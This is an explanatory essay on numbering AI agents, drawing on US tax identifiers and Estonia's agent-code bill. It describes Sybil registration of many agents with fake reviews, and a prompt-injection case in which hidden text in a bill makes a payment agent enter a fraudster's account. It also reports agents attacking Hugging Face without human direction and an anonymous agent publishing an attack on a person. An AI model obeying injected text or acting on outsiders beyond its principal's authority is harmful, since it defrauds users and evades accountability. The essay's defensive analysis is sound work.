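The difficulty in numbering agents is deciding what one number stands for, not finding enough numbers. If 100 million people each needed one number for all their agents, the old nine-digit series would have room for ten times as many people. If every instance needed its own number, the issuer would have to add a billion entries a day and link each to someone responsible for it.

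### One operator posing as many

People can misjudge how many parties they are dealing with even when a register clearly defines what counts as one agent and has no duplicate numbers. One operator could carry out what computer scientists call a Sybil attack by registering a thousand agents and using them to post a thousand favourable reviews, or to book every table at a restaurant that allows one booking per agent.

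Creating many valid identities is different from impersonating an existing agent. Ramil and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing for that agent. They add that this does not stop someone from creating many new identities, and they rely on registration fees to deter that. But their threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, in which case the fees would deter few of them.

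An existing register shows how easy it can be to register many agents. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single organisation controls), started in January 2026, and anyone can register an agent without permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May. On one of them, Ethereum, 1% of the wallets (the accounts that hold the registrations) owned 58.5% of the agents, and one transaction registered 182 agents.

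Some of this concentration is legitimate, because platforms register agents for other people. An account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 registrations to separate addresses. Many registrations do not represent a working agent. Only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing at least one service.

ERC-8004 also lets users rate agents but forbids an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it. An owner can get round this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour in 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid rating left. The median cost of building or ruining a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other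 two chains.

Proof of personhood is a family of methods for showing that an account belongs to a unique human. These methods would not be enough on their own to show that agents are distinct, because one person can run any number of agents, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Web 4.0*. Their survey of agents and blockchains lists the problem as open and finds no current standard that guarantees agents are distinct.

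The tax system does not try to limit the number of companies, but the Internal Revenue Service can use the responsible party named on each application to connect one person's companies. An agent register could likewise allow each person any number of agents and still help a restaurant limit each person to one table, if the issuer had checked the person's identity and recorded which agents were theirs. ERC-8004 links an agent only to a wallet, and one person can open any number of wallets.

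## Which agents need a number of their own

Under US tax law, a business with one owner can use its owner's tax number even if it is a separate company under state law. It needs its own number only in certain circumstances, and an agent might need one in similar circumstances.

### When a business uses its owner's number

A limited liability company (LLC) with one owner is normally a disregarded entity, meaning the IRS treats its income as the owner's. The regulation in the eCFR generally requires the LLC to use the owner's number. If it later becomes a separate taxpayer, for example because the owner chooses to have it taxed as a corporation, it must use its own EIN instead.

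An LLC can also need both numbers at once, for different activities. According to the IRS, an LLC with employees reports their wages under its own EIN, because employment tax rules treat it as separate from its owner. But if a client asks the same LLC for a tax number, it should give the owner's, because the client's payment counts as the owner's income. An LLC without employees may not need an EIN for federal tax, though it may need one to open a bank account. The IRS expects most new LLCs of this kind to need one.

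The rules are stricter for foreign owners. A foreigner could once own a US LLC that had no EIN and filed no tax return. In May 2016, the Treasury and the IRS explained in the Federal Register (2016), the US government's official journal, that an LLC without an EIN never had to name a responsible party, so the United States could not tell other governments who was behind it. They proposed that every such foreign-owned LLC get an EIN and use it to report its dealings with its owner, even if the owner already reported the income. They estimated that the record-keeping would take each LLC about ten hours a year. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register that December.

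Some trusts can also do without a number. If tax law treats one person as the owner of the whole trust, the trustee can give banks and other payers that person's name and number. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the owner to first sign a form confirming the number under penalty of perjury. A trust with two or more owners must give payers its own number, and the trustee reports each owner's share separately. A married couple who file a joint return count as one owner. A trust with a foreign owner, or with any assets abroad, cannot use the owner's number.

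The owner's number is enough when a business has one owner, the authorities can reach that owner, and the owner's tax return covers what the business does. A business needs its own number when it hires employees, has several owners or belongs to someone abroad.

### A test for agents

These rules can be adapted into a test for agents. The test is a construction for this comparison and does not come from any law or published proposal. It asks five questions:

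1. Does the agent act on outsiders without its principal present?
2. Does it persist between tasks?
3. Does it move money or make commitments that bind its principal?
4. Does it serve more than one principal?
5. Does it act where the principal is not evident, meaning that a counterparty cannot easily tell who the principal is or reach them?

An agent needs its own number if it independently acts on outsiders, persists, and either lacks a single evident principal or can spend money or make promises. An agent that never independently acts on outsiders doesn't need a public number. One that does, but doesn't persist, can use the number of the agent or person that started it. One that persists but has a single evident principal and can't spend or promise anything can use the principal's number.

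The questions about money, multiple principals and hidden principals correspond to the rules for bank accounts, shared trusts and foreign-owned LLCs. Tax law needs no question about persistence because a company exists until someone dissolves it, whereas an agent may not last long enough for anyone to deal with it twice.

MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, would have needed a number under this test even though it spent no money. It acted alone and continued from one task to the next, and nobody could identify its operator.

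"A number of its own" here means a number different from the principal's, so that a shop can refuse the agent without refusing the principal. Several agents with the same principal might still share such a number.

| Class of agent | Own number? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant used interactively | No | The user is present and decides what to do with the answers. |
| Internal workflow agent | No | It deals only with the organisation that runs it. |
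| Sub-agent | No, it uses its parent agent's | It usually ends with its task. |
| Personal delegate | Yes | It books and pays while its user is elsewhere. |
| Company agent facing customers | Yes, if it can commit the company | An agent that only gives out information can use the company's number. |
| Agent serving many clients on one platform | Yes | A client's number would not show that the same agent also acts for others. |
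| Agent run from abroad | Yes | A counterparty may be unable to reach the principal. |
| Agent holding funds | Yes | Anyone it owes money needs to know which agent holds the funds and for whom. |
| Agent with no known owner | Not until someone answers for it | The number would lead to nobody. |
| Agent doing licensed work | Sometimes a second number | A regulator may need to find all its work in that profession. |

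### Chat assistants

Suppose a tenant asks a chat assistant to draft a complaint, edits the draft and sends it to the landlord. The landlord is dealing with the tenant, and a number for the assistant would identify only the software that helped with the wording. The tenant would be responsible for any false accusation in the letter.

The assistant could still harm the tenant, for instance with bad legal advice. But the tenant knows which company provides the assistant, and the company can identify the conversation from its own records, so a public number would add little.

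People may still want to know that they are dealing with a machine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that agents outside the high-risk category are still subject to transparency duties. People must be told that they are interacting with an AI, and synthetic content must carry a machine-readable mark. Neither duty depends on giving each assistant a number.

The exemption should apply to a use rather than a product, because many chat assistants can now also browse and buy. If the tenant leaves the assistant to find and book a removal van, the assistant becomes a personal delegate for that task. An LLC likewise uses its owner's number for some purposes and its own for others.

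An assistant that fills a shopping basket while its user watches, and leaves the user to click "buy", is harder to classify. The user commits to the purchase, so the test does not require the assistant to have a number. But the shop may be unable to tell this visit from one by an unattended agent. It would have to either trust the assistant's provider to say whether the user was present or ask for a number in both cases.

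### Internal workflow agents

An internal workflow agent might sort a company's invoices or check its code. The company is both the agent's principal and the only party the agent deals with. The company needs to know which agent did what, but it can assign identifiers itself, much as it gives employees staff numbers.

Two arrangements for identifying an organisation's own agents do not need a national number. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for assessing agents that organisations build for themselves. The user records each agent's name, ID, type, industry and region, then scores it on twelve dimensions. On autonomy, for example, an agent that needs human approval for every action gets the lowest score, and one that runs with no real-time oversight gets the highest. Blycha and colleagues report that the Australian government also expects its agencies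 to give each agent a unique identity and access only to the information and tools it needs.

Internal agents can nevertheless affect outsiders. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the commentator Sinead Bovell argues that a company with 100,000 agents would not need a licence for each one. An agent that reviews résumés would not need one, but agents that handle high-value transactions or negotiate outside the firm would have to be tied to a corporate licence.

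The résumé reviewer is a debatable example, because it could keep people from getting jobs without ever contacting them. But rejected applicants know which company turned them down, so they do not need the agent's number to complain. A regulator looking for bias would want to know which other employers use the same product. A register of products would help with that, unlike numbers for each employer's agents.

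An internal agent may also reach outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acting without human direction attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), whose AI Frontiers essay proposes pseudonymous IDs for agents, note that the attack was eventually traceable to OpenAI. An agent that breaks into a system has no need to present a number, so containing internal agents and logging what they do is better protection than numbering them all in advance.

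An internal agent needs a number once its job includes dealing with outsiders on its own, for example if the company lets its invoice agent negotiate payment dates with suppliers. Its owner should register it before allowing it to do so.

### Sub-agents

A sub-agent may well contact outsiders, but it usually exists for one task. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, expects agents to work in groups, on many sub-tasks and for limited periods, so those responsible for them would need to issue and revoke credentials frequently, even "on the fly". GLEIF warns that this may be difficult for systems that depend on an outside issuer at every step.

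Hadfield and colleagues want a scheme that works for agents that last from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. If an issuer took one second to process an application, that would be 50 times the lifespan of a 20-millisecond agent.

Under US tax law, a company that an S corporation owns outright and has elected to treat as part of itself must generally use its parent's EIN while the election lasts. According to the eCFR, it must stop using the parent's number and use its own when the election ends. A sub-agent could similarly use its parent agent's number, with a suffix to distinguish it from other sub-agents. If it carried on after its task or started working for someone else, it would need its own number.

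Someone still has to record what each suffix refers to. In AULA, the registration scheme that Blycha and colleagues propose, each sub-agent has a "child entry" under its parent. The sub-agent's authority cannot be wider than its parent's, and the entry still links its actions to a responsible person after the sub-agent no longer exists. A hotel could then block the parent agent after a bad booking, and an investigator could find the sub-agent that made it.

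Sharing a number works best if one deployer runs the whole group of agents. If an agent passes work to another company's agent, the second agent has its own deployer and perhaps other clients. It should use its own number and record the number of the agent that gave it the work.

### Shared agents and agents with money

Suppose a bookkeeping platform runs one agent for 500 small firms, and the agent starts ordering stock twice. Each supplier sees a duplicate order from a different firm. The suppliers need the agent's own number to see that the duplicates have a common cause, and the client's number to know whom to bill.

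An agent that acts for several clients should present its own number and name the client for each order. Similarly, a trust with several owners gives payers its own number and reports each owner's share. A couple who share a household assistant might count as one principal, just as spouses who file a joint return count as one owner of a trust.

An agent can hold funds in its owner's account or through a separate legal entity. Money in the owner's account belongs to the owner, and the agent's number mainly shows which agent spent it. A separate entity could own the money itself, and a US bank would generally require the entity to have an EIN before opening an account.

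Legislatures may create such entities. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for a Delaware proposal to create an "artificial intelligence company", which would give an autonomous system a legal identity and claimants an entity to sue for damages. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to give agents legal personhood through companies like the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues proposed. If a legislature made such a company a separate taxpayer, the company would need an entity number, as an LLC does when it stops being a disregarded entity. An agent can have a number without being a legal person or a separate taxpayer, and Hadfield and colleagues doubt that accountability requires personhood.

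### A second number for licensed work

The IRS says anyone who prepares or helps prepare a US federal tax return for pay must have a preparer tax identification number (PTIN) and put it on the return. An IRS announcement quoted in *It's PTIN Renewal Season* (O'Bannon, 2025) limits this to people who work on "all or substantially all" of a return. More than 800,000 people in the United States prepare returns for pay.

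A PTIN identifies a person in one line of work. It does not replace the holder's Social Security number, which the IRS uses to check for an earlier PTIN. Accountants and lawyers need one in addition to their professional licences. According to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions*, every PTIN expires on 31 December, and a new one or a renewal costs $18.75 for 2027. Preparers who take a year off can make theirs inactive, but must reactivate it before they prepare returns for pay again.

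The IRS can use the PTIN to connect returns that have different taxpayers but the same preparer. Suppose an agent claims the same invalid deduction on 10,000 returns. If the returns carried only the taxpayers' numbers, they would look like 10,000 separate mistakes. If one human preparer signed them all, the IRS could connect them by that person's PTIN. But if 500 preparers used the same agent and each signed 20 returns, the IRS would need a second number, one for the agent, to connect all 10,000.

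Medicine and law raise the same problem, but many of their professional rules apply only to registered people. Blycha and colleagues suggest amending such laws to recognise a registered AI system, tied to a registered individual who answers for it. The profession's insurance and disciplinary rules would then cover the system's work. An agent that drafted wills, for instance, would have a number linked to a particular solicitor.

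This number could be useful even for a chat assistant that is otherwise exempt. A patient who asks for a diagnosis is present throughout, but usually cannot judge the answer as well as a tenant can judge a draft letter. A limit like the PTIN's "all or substantially all" could exclude minor help, so that an agent would need the number to produce a diagnosis but not to correct the spelling in a doctor's notes.

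All running copies of an agent, as a firm has configured it, should share one number. That would be enough to connect the returns they prepare. At the price of a PTIN, separate numbers for 100,000 copies of a tax agent would cost a firm almost $1.9 million a year.

A second number is worthwhile only if the regulator of a particular activity keeps its own register and can suspend the agent from that activity alone. An agent could then lose the right to prepare tax returns and still book its client's travel. If not, the main register could list the agent's licensed activities and the professional responsible for each. This may be the better choice for law and medicine in the United States, because the states license those professions and an agent working nationally might otherwise need dozens of numbers.

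### Requirements that rise with the stakes

Hadfield and colleagues would base requirements on what an agent is doing rather than on its class. They compare agents to people, who need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Agents might have to provide further information before opening accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. In ordinary dealings, a counterparty could choose to ignore identity, confirm only that the agent had an ID, or ask for details such as its principal and the limits of its authority.

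The essay exposes a gap in the five-question test, which covers whether an agent spends money but not what it buys. A $200 order for biological material could be far more dangerous than a $20,000 order for furniture. Both agents would need a number, but the seller of the biological material should ask for more evidence. The test can determine whether an agent needs a number, but the checks on each transaction should depend on its risk.

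Optional checks also have a weakness, because the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who gets hurt. A web host might accept an anonymous agent's payment, leaving the victim of a post on that site with no number to trace. The test would require the agent to have a number whether or not the host wanted it.

Blycha and colleagues set a single threshold, requiring every agent that acts in "consequential activity" to register. Their system governs acts with legal consequences, such as committing a principal to a transaction or acting on another organisation's data. The second example shows another gap in the test. Suppose a university's agent regularly collects patient records from a hospital. The agent has one evident principal and spends nothing, so the test would let it use the university's number, but the hospital would surely want to know which of the university's agents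 had the records. Accepting confidential data should therefore count as a commitment, because the principal takes on a duty to protect it.

Another proposal is to register agents when they are created, because an agent that registers later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. This would be excessive for a chat assistant that never acts alone, but the same reasoning supports requiring a number before an agent makes its first payment.

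Their paper also describes a scheme with tiers, which comes from the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels:

- **Basic registration** gives the agent a unique identifier.
- **Standard registration** also records attributes such as its function, responsible deployer, access to data and level of autonomy, and brings legal protections for the deployer.
- **Full registration** adds a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

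A personal assistant that books restaurants might need only basic registration, while an agent that holds large sums of money might need full registration. An agent could move to a higher level of registration and keep its number, because the levels differ in what its deployer must record and guarantee.

### The case for no classes

One argument against classes is that people would disagree about which agents belong in each. Similar problems have already arisen under EU law, which sorts AI systems by risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a study of 106 uses of AI, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The study dates from March 2023, before the EU AI Act took its final form, but the paper finds similar ambiguities for agents. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains a company's staff belongs in the same category as one used by a vocational college.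 An agent that analyses leases might enter the high-risk category when someone uses it in a lawsuit.

The five-question test is based on an agent's conduct rather than its industry, which should avoid some of these disputes but would cause others. A customer service agent that says "you should get a refund" might be giving information or making a promise. In a case cited by Blycha and colleagues, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. A company could not safely rely on its own labelling of an agent as one that only gives information.

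Deployers would also have a reason to choose the class with the fewest duties. They could describe an agent as internal while letting it email suppliers, or restart it after every task so that it never seemed to persist. Such gaps can last for years. The IRS began allowing disregarded entities in 1997 but did not require all foreign-owned ones, such as LLCs, to get a number until it adopted a rule in 2016.

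A simpler scheme would impose the same minimum on every agent. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a study of the agent platform Agentverse, proposes that every hosted agent should have an unalterable log of its actions and a way to refer decisions to a human. Regulated industries could opt for more. This would avoid arguments about which agents are exempt, at least on a platform that can build the log into its service. The proposal is based on a single platform, and meeting its minimum would not by itself let an outsider identify whose agent has contacted them.

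Another option is to number only principals. GLEIF argues that an agent's identity must connect to the organisation behind it, and that GLEIF's Legal Entity Identifier already gives organisations a suitable number. GLEIF has an interest in the answer, but the idea has advantages. Nobody would need to classify the agent, and an agent that changed its job would keep the same number. However, numbering only principals would not help the suppliers who received duplicate orders from one agent acting for 500 firms.

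A scheme without classes has fewer boundaries to draw, but it still needs one. If every agent must register, someone has to decide whether a chat assistant or a sub-agent that runs for 20 milliseconds counts as an agent. Requiring registration only for consequential activity means deciding which activity is consequential.

Giving each class a different kind of number is open to stronger objections than exempting some agents. If the number showed the class, a personal assistant that started serving paying clients would need a new one, and shops that had blocked the old number might not recognise the assistant. A single series of numbers for all classes would avoid this.

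Deployers would still be tempted to claim that their agents do not need a number. Werbach's scheme gives them a reason to register anyway, because higher levels bring legal protection, though that protection could leave victims with less to claim. According to Blycha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to register some systems even when they decide those systems are not high-risk. An agent register could similarly require a company to file one entry listing the kinds of agent it considers exempt and why. An investigator who found one of those agents negotiating with suppliers could then hold the company to its statement.

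## Agents acting for a private person

An agent that books and pays while its user is elsewhere needs its own number under the five-question test, and Estonia is preparing a law that would provide one. The *agent code* would show that an AI agent took an action and whose agent it was. The cabinet approved the bill in November 2026, five months after the government announced the idea. By then the plan had become much narrower and had drawn sharp criticism, including from a company that helped build Estonia's digital state.

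### The personal code and mandates

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, or *isikukood*. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. Luukas Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, compares the code to an address that every system can use to find the same person. Ilves, who favours the agent code, is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government but writes in a personal capacity.

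Estonia's state databases exchange information over X-Road, which carries several billion queries a year, most of them between machines. Both databases in an exchange use the personal code to identify the person a query is about. The code does not need to be secret, because nobody can log in or sign with it alone. People log in and sign with an ID card or one of two phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, and a PIN. Estonians make more than 100 million digital signatures a year, or roughly 70 per inhabitant.

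They also use these identities to act for one another. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own name, using rights the company has given her, so she never needs the owner's login. A parent can see a child's prescriptions and school records. On a company's bank account, one user may be able to see the balance and another to prepare payments, while only a board member can approve payments above a certain amount.

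Each of these arrangements depends on a *mandate*, a recorded grant of limited authority. As Ilves describes it, a mandate links the identifier of whoever grants the authority to that of whoever receives it, and specifies what the authority covers and when it ends. The grants can be very specific. Ilves found at least 191 separate permissions he could give someone for tax and customs reporting alone.

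When an accountant logs in, the tax office's system shows that she is not the client, what the client has authorized her to do and when that authority expires. If an AI agent does the same work with the client's login, the system registers only the client. Although software can already prepare the tax return, it cannot receive a mandate because it has no identifier to enter in the record. The agent code is meant to supply one.

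Private users might struggle to choose among the 191 permissions. A company can ask its accountant which ones she needs, but someone who wants help with one tax return may tick them all, which would give the agent nearly as much access as the owner's login did. A few ready-made mandates, such as "view only" or "prepare but do not submit", would probably protect more people than a long list.

### From the announcement to the bill

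Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced Estonia's plan to issue ID codes to AI agents in a post on X on 16 June 2026, calling the code an "AI personal identification code", according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Government of Estonia published a fuller announcement the next day, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The codes would be for agents acting for people, companies or other organisations. A user could limit an agent to viewing data, for example, or allow it to prepare a document, draw up a payment, or spend up to a set limit. Michal wanted to end the practice of letting an assistant see and do everything its user can.

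The announcement set no start date and did not define what would count as one agent. Many readers took it to mean that every agent would get a code. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* described the plan that way, and a Bloomberg headline presented Estonia as granting legal rights to bots. Ilves objected in August that Estonia was extending to software the system of mandates that people already used, and was not now trying to give agents rights or legal personhood.

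He described the design then under discussion:

- A person, and perhaps also a company, would request an additional identifier in the same format as the personal code.
- The new codes would form a visibly separate series, provisionally starting with 9. The first digit of an ordinary code shows the holder's sex and century of birth, and none starts with 9.
- A separate register would hold the codes and tie each one to its owner.
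- The owner would attach mandates to the code, of the same kind that people already grant each other.

Keeping the format would let a bank or tax office that stores eleven-digit codes in its list of mandates store an agent code in the same place. But any software that works out a date of birth from the code would need to be changed so that it does not read a 9 as a century.

By October the government had drafted a law that narrowed the plan. Originally, both people and companies could have registered agents, and each person could have registered several. Under the draft, only individuals could take part at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR. Liina Vahtras, the minister for the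 economy and industry, defended the need for a law by saying that people already let agents read their email, compare phone plans and buy flights, and that some give agents their credit card details to make payments.

*Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill, which would amend the Public Information Act, on 12 November. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must approve it before it becomes law. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the stated aims are to distinguish what a person does from what that person's agent does, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. The article adds that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

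### What the code identifies

In Ilves's design, the "AI ID code" is a number that belongs to a person, not to a piece of software as the name suggests. It identifies that person when they act through software. Ilves calls it a "digital twin" of its owner, but he is unhappy with the term and asks readers for a better one.

Ilves credits the reasoning to Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer. Someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, so registering each one would be hopeless. The person instead needs one separate identity to entrust to whichever software is doing the work. The owner can then change AI providers without notifying the register, and nobody has to decide whether an updated assistant is still the same agent.

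The October limit of one agent per person fits awkwardly with this. If the register lists software, the owner must choose one agent to register, update the entry whenever they switch agents, and leave any others without a code. If it lists only codes, the limit means one code per person, and that code can stand for many agents. The second reading is closer to Ilves's design and much easier to administer. But unless the law is worded clearly, an official could read it the first way and treat an owner's second assistant as unregistered.

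Agents that share one code also share any permissions attached to it. Suppose a woman uses one agent for her tax return and another to look for cheap flights. If she attaches her tax mandate to their shared code, the flight agent can open her tax records. That would bring back, on a smaller scale, the excessive access that Michal set out to end. To prevent this, she would need to give each agent its own cryptographic key, and the tax office would have to accept the mandate only from the agent with the right key.

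Mandates can also form a chain. A father can look up his daughter's prescriptions because the health portal recognises him as her parent. If he asks his agent to check them, the agent's authority depends on his. The portal would need a rule on whether he can pass that access on. The rule might differ for an accountant, whose clients may have hired her on the understanding that she would look at their books herself. Estonia's existing mandates could be used to apply such a rule, since each link could be a separate record with its own limits, but someone would still have to decide what the rule should be.

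The code would also be better at revealing agents than at confirming humans. If the credential is sound, an action under an agent code came from software, but an action under a personal code could have come from the person or from an agent using that person's login. Registration would be voluntary under the draft, so people could keep letting agents use their logins without disclosing it. The bill can therefore meet its first aim, of telling people and their agents apart, only to the extent that people stop sharing their logins with agents.

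### Two numbers that start with 9

The ITIN, the US tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number, also starts with 9. Both schemes use the digit to distinguish a second series of numbers that otherwise look like the country's main personal number.

An agent code would differ from an ITIN in who holds it. An ITIN holder has no Social Security number and must give up the ITIN on getting one. An agent code would belong to someone who already has a personal code and would use both at once. ITIN applicants also have to prove who they are, whereas an Estonian requesting an agent code has already passed an identity check and could log in.

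A tax office should put a return filed under an agent code in the owner's file, with a note that the owner's agent sent it. The IRS is right to open a file for each new ITIN holder, because each is a new taxpayer. If the Estonian tax office did the same for each agent code, it would have two files for one person, as can happen in the United States when someone moves from an ITIN to a Social Security number.

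A closer American parallel is the employer identification number (EIN) of a sole proprietor, which identifies a role rather than a separate person. It normally covers all of the proprietor's businesses, as one agent code would cover all of a person's agents. But the EIN separates business affairs from private ones, whoever does the paperwork, while the agent code would separate what people do themselves from what they do through software. The same tax return could therefore carry the person's own number or the agent code, depending on who filled it in.

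### A payment the agent may prepare but not send

Suppose Kadri, who lives in Tartu, has an agent that handles her household bills. She wants it to prepare payments but not send them until she has checked them. An electricity bill for €84 arrives by email.

Without an agent code, Kadri gives the agent her bank login. The agent opens her account, fills in the payment and leaves it for her to approve. As far as the bank can tell, she logged in, prepared the payment and approved it herself. The limit she set exists only in her instructions to the agent. Company accounts already have a role for users who can prepare payments but not approve them, but the agent has no identity under which a bank could give it that role.

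With an agent code, and a bank that accepts it, the process could run as follows:

1. Kadri registers a code and gives her agent a key that proves its right to use the code.
2. She gives the code a mandate at her bank to prepare payments of up to €200 until the end of the year.
3. The agent reads the bill, logs in with the key and prepares the payment.
4. The bank checks the mandate and saves the payment as a draft.
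5. Kadri compares the draft with the bill, then approves it with her own PIN.

| Where the record is | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| Bank login | Kadri logged in | Kadri's agent code logged in |
| Bank draft | Kadri prepared €84 | Kadri's agent code prepared €84 under a mandate to prepare only |
| Bank approval | Kadri approved it | Kadri approved it |
| Agent code register | Nothing | The code belongs to Kadri |
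| Electricity company | Kadri paid €84 | Kadri paid €84 |
| AI provider's log | What the agent did for Kadri's account | What the agent did for Kadri's account |

The code changes the bank's records and adds an entry to the register. The electricity company would notice no difference and does not need to. The bank could not tell from the code which AI product Kadri uses, so an investigator who suspected a software fault would still have to ask her or her provider.

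The extra detail becomes useful when something goes wrong. For example, a fraudster might send a false bill containing hidden text that tricks the agent into entering the fraudster's account number. If Kadri glances at the amount and approves the payment, the agent code does not save her money, because she had the final say. But the bank's records show that the agent entered the account number and that Kadri approved it. Without the code, both steps would be under her name, and she would have trouble showing that the mistake began with the agent. If the bank found the same wrong account number in drafts from hundreds of agent codes, it could also suspect an attack on agents and warn their owners.

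Suppose the hidden text tells the agent to send the payment immediately. The attack may override a limit that exists only in Kadri's instructions, but if the bank enforces the limit, it refuses the payment and records the attempt. An Estonian working group's paper, "Kratt Nation", is named after the kratt, a creature in Estonian folklore that does its master's work. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*, the paper argues that the systems that receive an agent's actions should enforce its limits, as the bank does here.

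In this example, most of the protection comes from the mandate and the bank's enforcement of it. The code gives the bank something to attach the mandate to. Kadri could undo all of this protection by letting the agent keep her old login and PIN "just in case". The agent could then approve its own drafts, and the bank would record the approvals as hers.

### Cybernetica's objections and the minister's reply

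Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments on the October draft. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it.

The company's main technical argument, which development manager Arne Ansper gave to ERR, is that registering an agent does nothing to make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to log in and sign, comparable to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If its security were weaker than that and users gave it broad authority, the country's overall security could fall.

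This could happen to Kadri's bank account. A thief currently needs her card or phone, as well as her PIN, to empty it. Suppose she also lets her agent send payments, using a key stored in a file on her laptop. A thief who copies that file no longer needs the card, phone or PIN, even though her own login is as secure as before.

An agent cannot easily match the security of an ID card, which relies on a person being there to enter the PIN. An agent that pays bills while its owner sleeps must be able to use its key without the owner, so anyone who takes control of the agent can use the key too. A special chip could make the key harder to copy, but would not stop a hijacked agent from using it. Low spending limits and short mandates would reduce the damage.

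Ansper's warning applies most to agents that can sign. When Kadri's agent only prepares payments, it needs a secure login but no signature, since she signs everything herself. A thief with its key could fill her account with false drafts, and might occasionally fool her with one, but could not take the money directly. A first version of the scheme that let agents only view and prepare would avoid much of the signing problem, though a thief could still do harm by viewing private information such as health records.

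Whether weak registration would be worse than none depends on what people would do without it. Someone who now gives an agent a full bank login would probably be safer with a poorly protected code and a narrow mandate, while someone who now pays every bill in person would be less safe. Vahtras's examples suggest that many people already share full logins, though she gave no figures, and an official scheme would presumably also attract people who now pay in person.

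Vahtras replied to the critics that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a good answer to anyone who feared that Estonia was creating artificial citizens, but it does not deal with Ansper's point, because even a code that is only a label needs protection. Kadri's agent code would be no more secret than her personal code. If a bank or shop accepted it without proof, a stranger's software could present it and leave a record that pointed to her.

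Estonia's data protection regulator has raised a related doubt about what an entry in the register could prove. The entry would show that a code belonged to Kadri, but not that she had asked for a particular payment, or even that her agent had made it. To prove that she had asked for it, an investigator would need the mandate and her instructions to the agent. Proving that the agent had made the payment would require evidence that its key had been used and that nobody had stolen it.

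Besides Cybernetica, practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft by 19 October, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). No ministry had approved the draft by the end of the 12-day consultation. The only government body that had was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The ministries' silence is weak evidence of opposition, since 12 days is little time to study a new kind of identity, but it isn't evidence of support either. The cabinet approved the bill less than a month later.

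### Getting services to accept the code

Even a secure code would be of little use to Kadri if the services she deals with ignored it. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) has a separate project for this side of the problem. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the work on AI identity covers how a person or business gives an agent authority, while Reason Reserve covers how a public institution checks that authority, allows the right actions and keeps them traceable. The two projects inform each other but are not one system, and a person could have a valid code before any office was ready to check what it allowed.

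Estonia's data tracker, a digital service that shows people which state bodies have looked at their personal data, suggests that voluntary acceptance may be slow. It has been available since 2017 and has exposed several cases of misuse, but state agencies join by choice and it covers only 22 databases. In late November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to extend it to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). That bill also amends the Public Information Act but is separate from the one on agent codes.

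Agent codes might spread faster, because a bank that accepted them would have fewer customers handing their logins to software. But each bank would first have to build the checks, and would gain little until many of its customers had codes. Customers would have little reason to register until their banks accepted the codes. Public services could solve this by accepting the codes first, starting with the tax office, which already lets people grant very detailed mandates.

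## Agents acting for companies and public bodies

Estonia's October draft limited the agent code to individuals at first, and companies may need such a code less. A US corporation already has an EIN, which is linked to a named individual responsible for the corporation. A second such number for the corporation's AI purchasing agent would be linked to the same corporation and individual. It would help only someone who needed to distinguish that agent from the corporation's other agents or recognise it at another company.

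A company's payroll may identify a human worker by two kinds of number. Each employee has a Social Security number, which the company did not assign and which the employee keeps after changing jobs. The company may also assign a staff number, which has no meaning outside the company. An agent could have either kind of number, unless it worked for an A-corp, which would have its own company number.

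### Two ways to number a company's agents

In one design, the company adds a serial number to its own number. A retailer with the number 12-3456789 might call its refund agent 12-3456789-0042. No other company's agent could have the same identifier, and the retailer could number a new agent instantly without applying to anyone. The retailer would keep the list that shows which agent is 0042.

In the other design, an outside issuer gives each agent a number and keeps the record linked to it. The issuer might be a public office or one of several competing registrars, as in *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft for an internet standard. The company would have to apply for each number, report changes and probably pay a fee.

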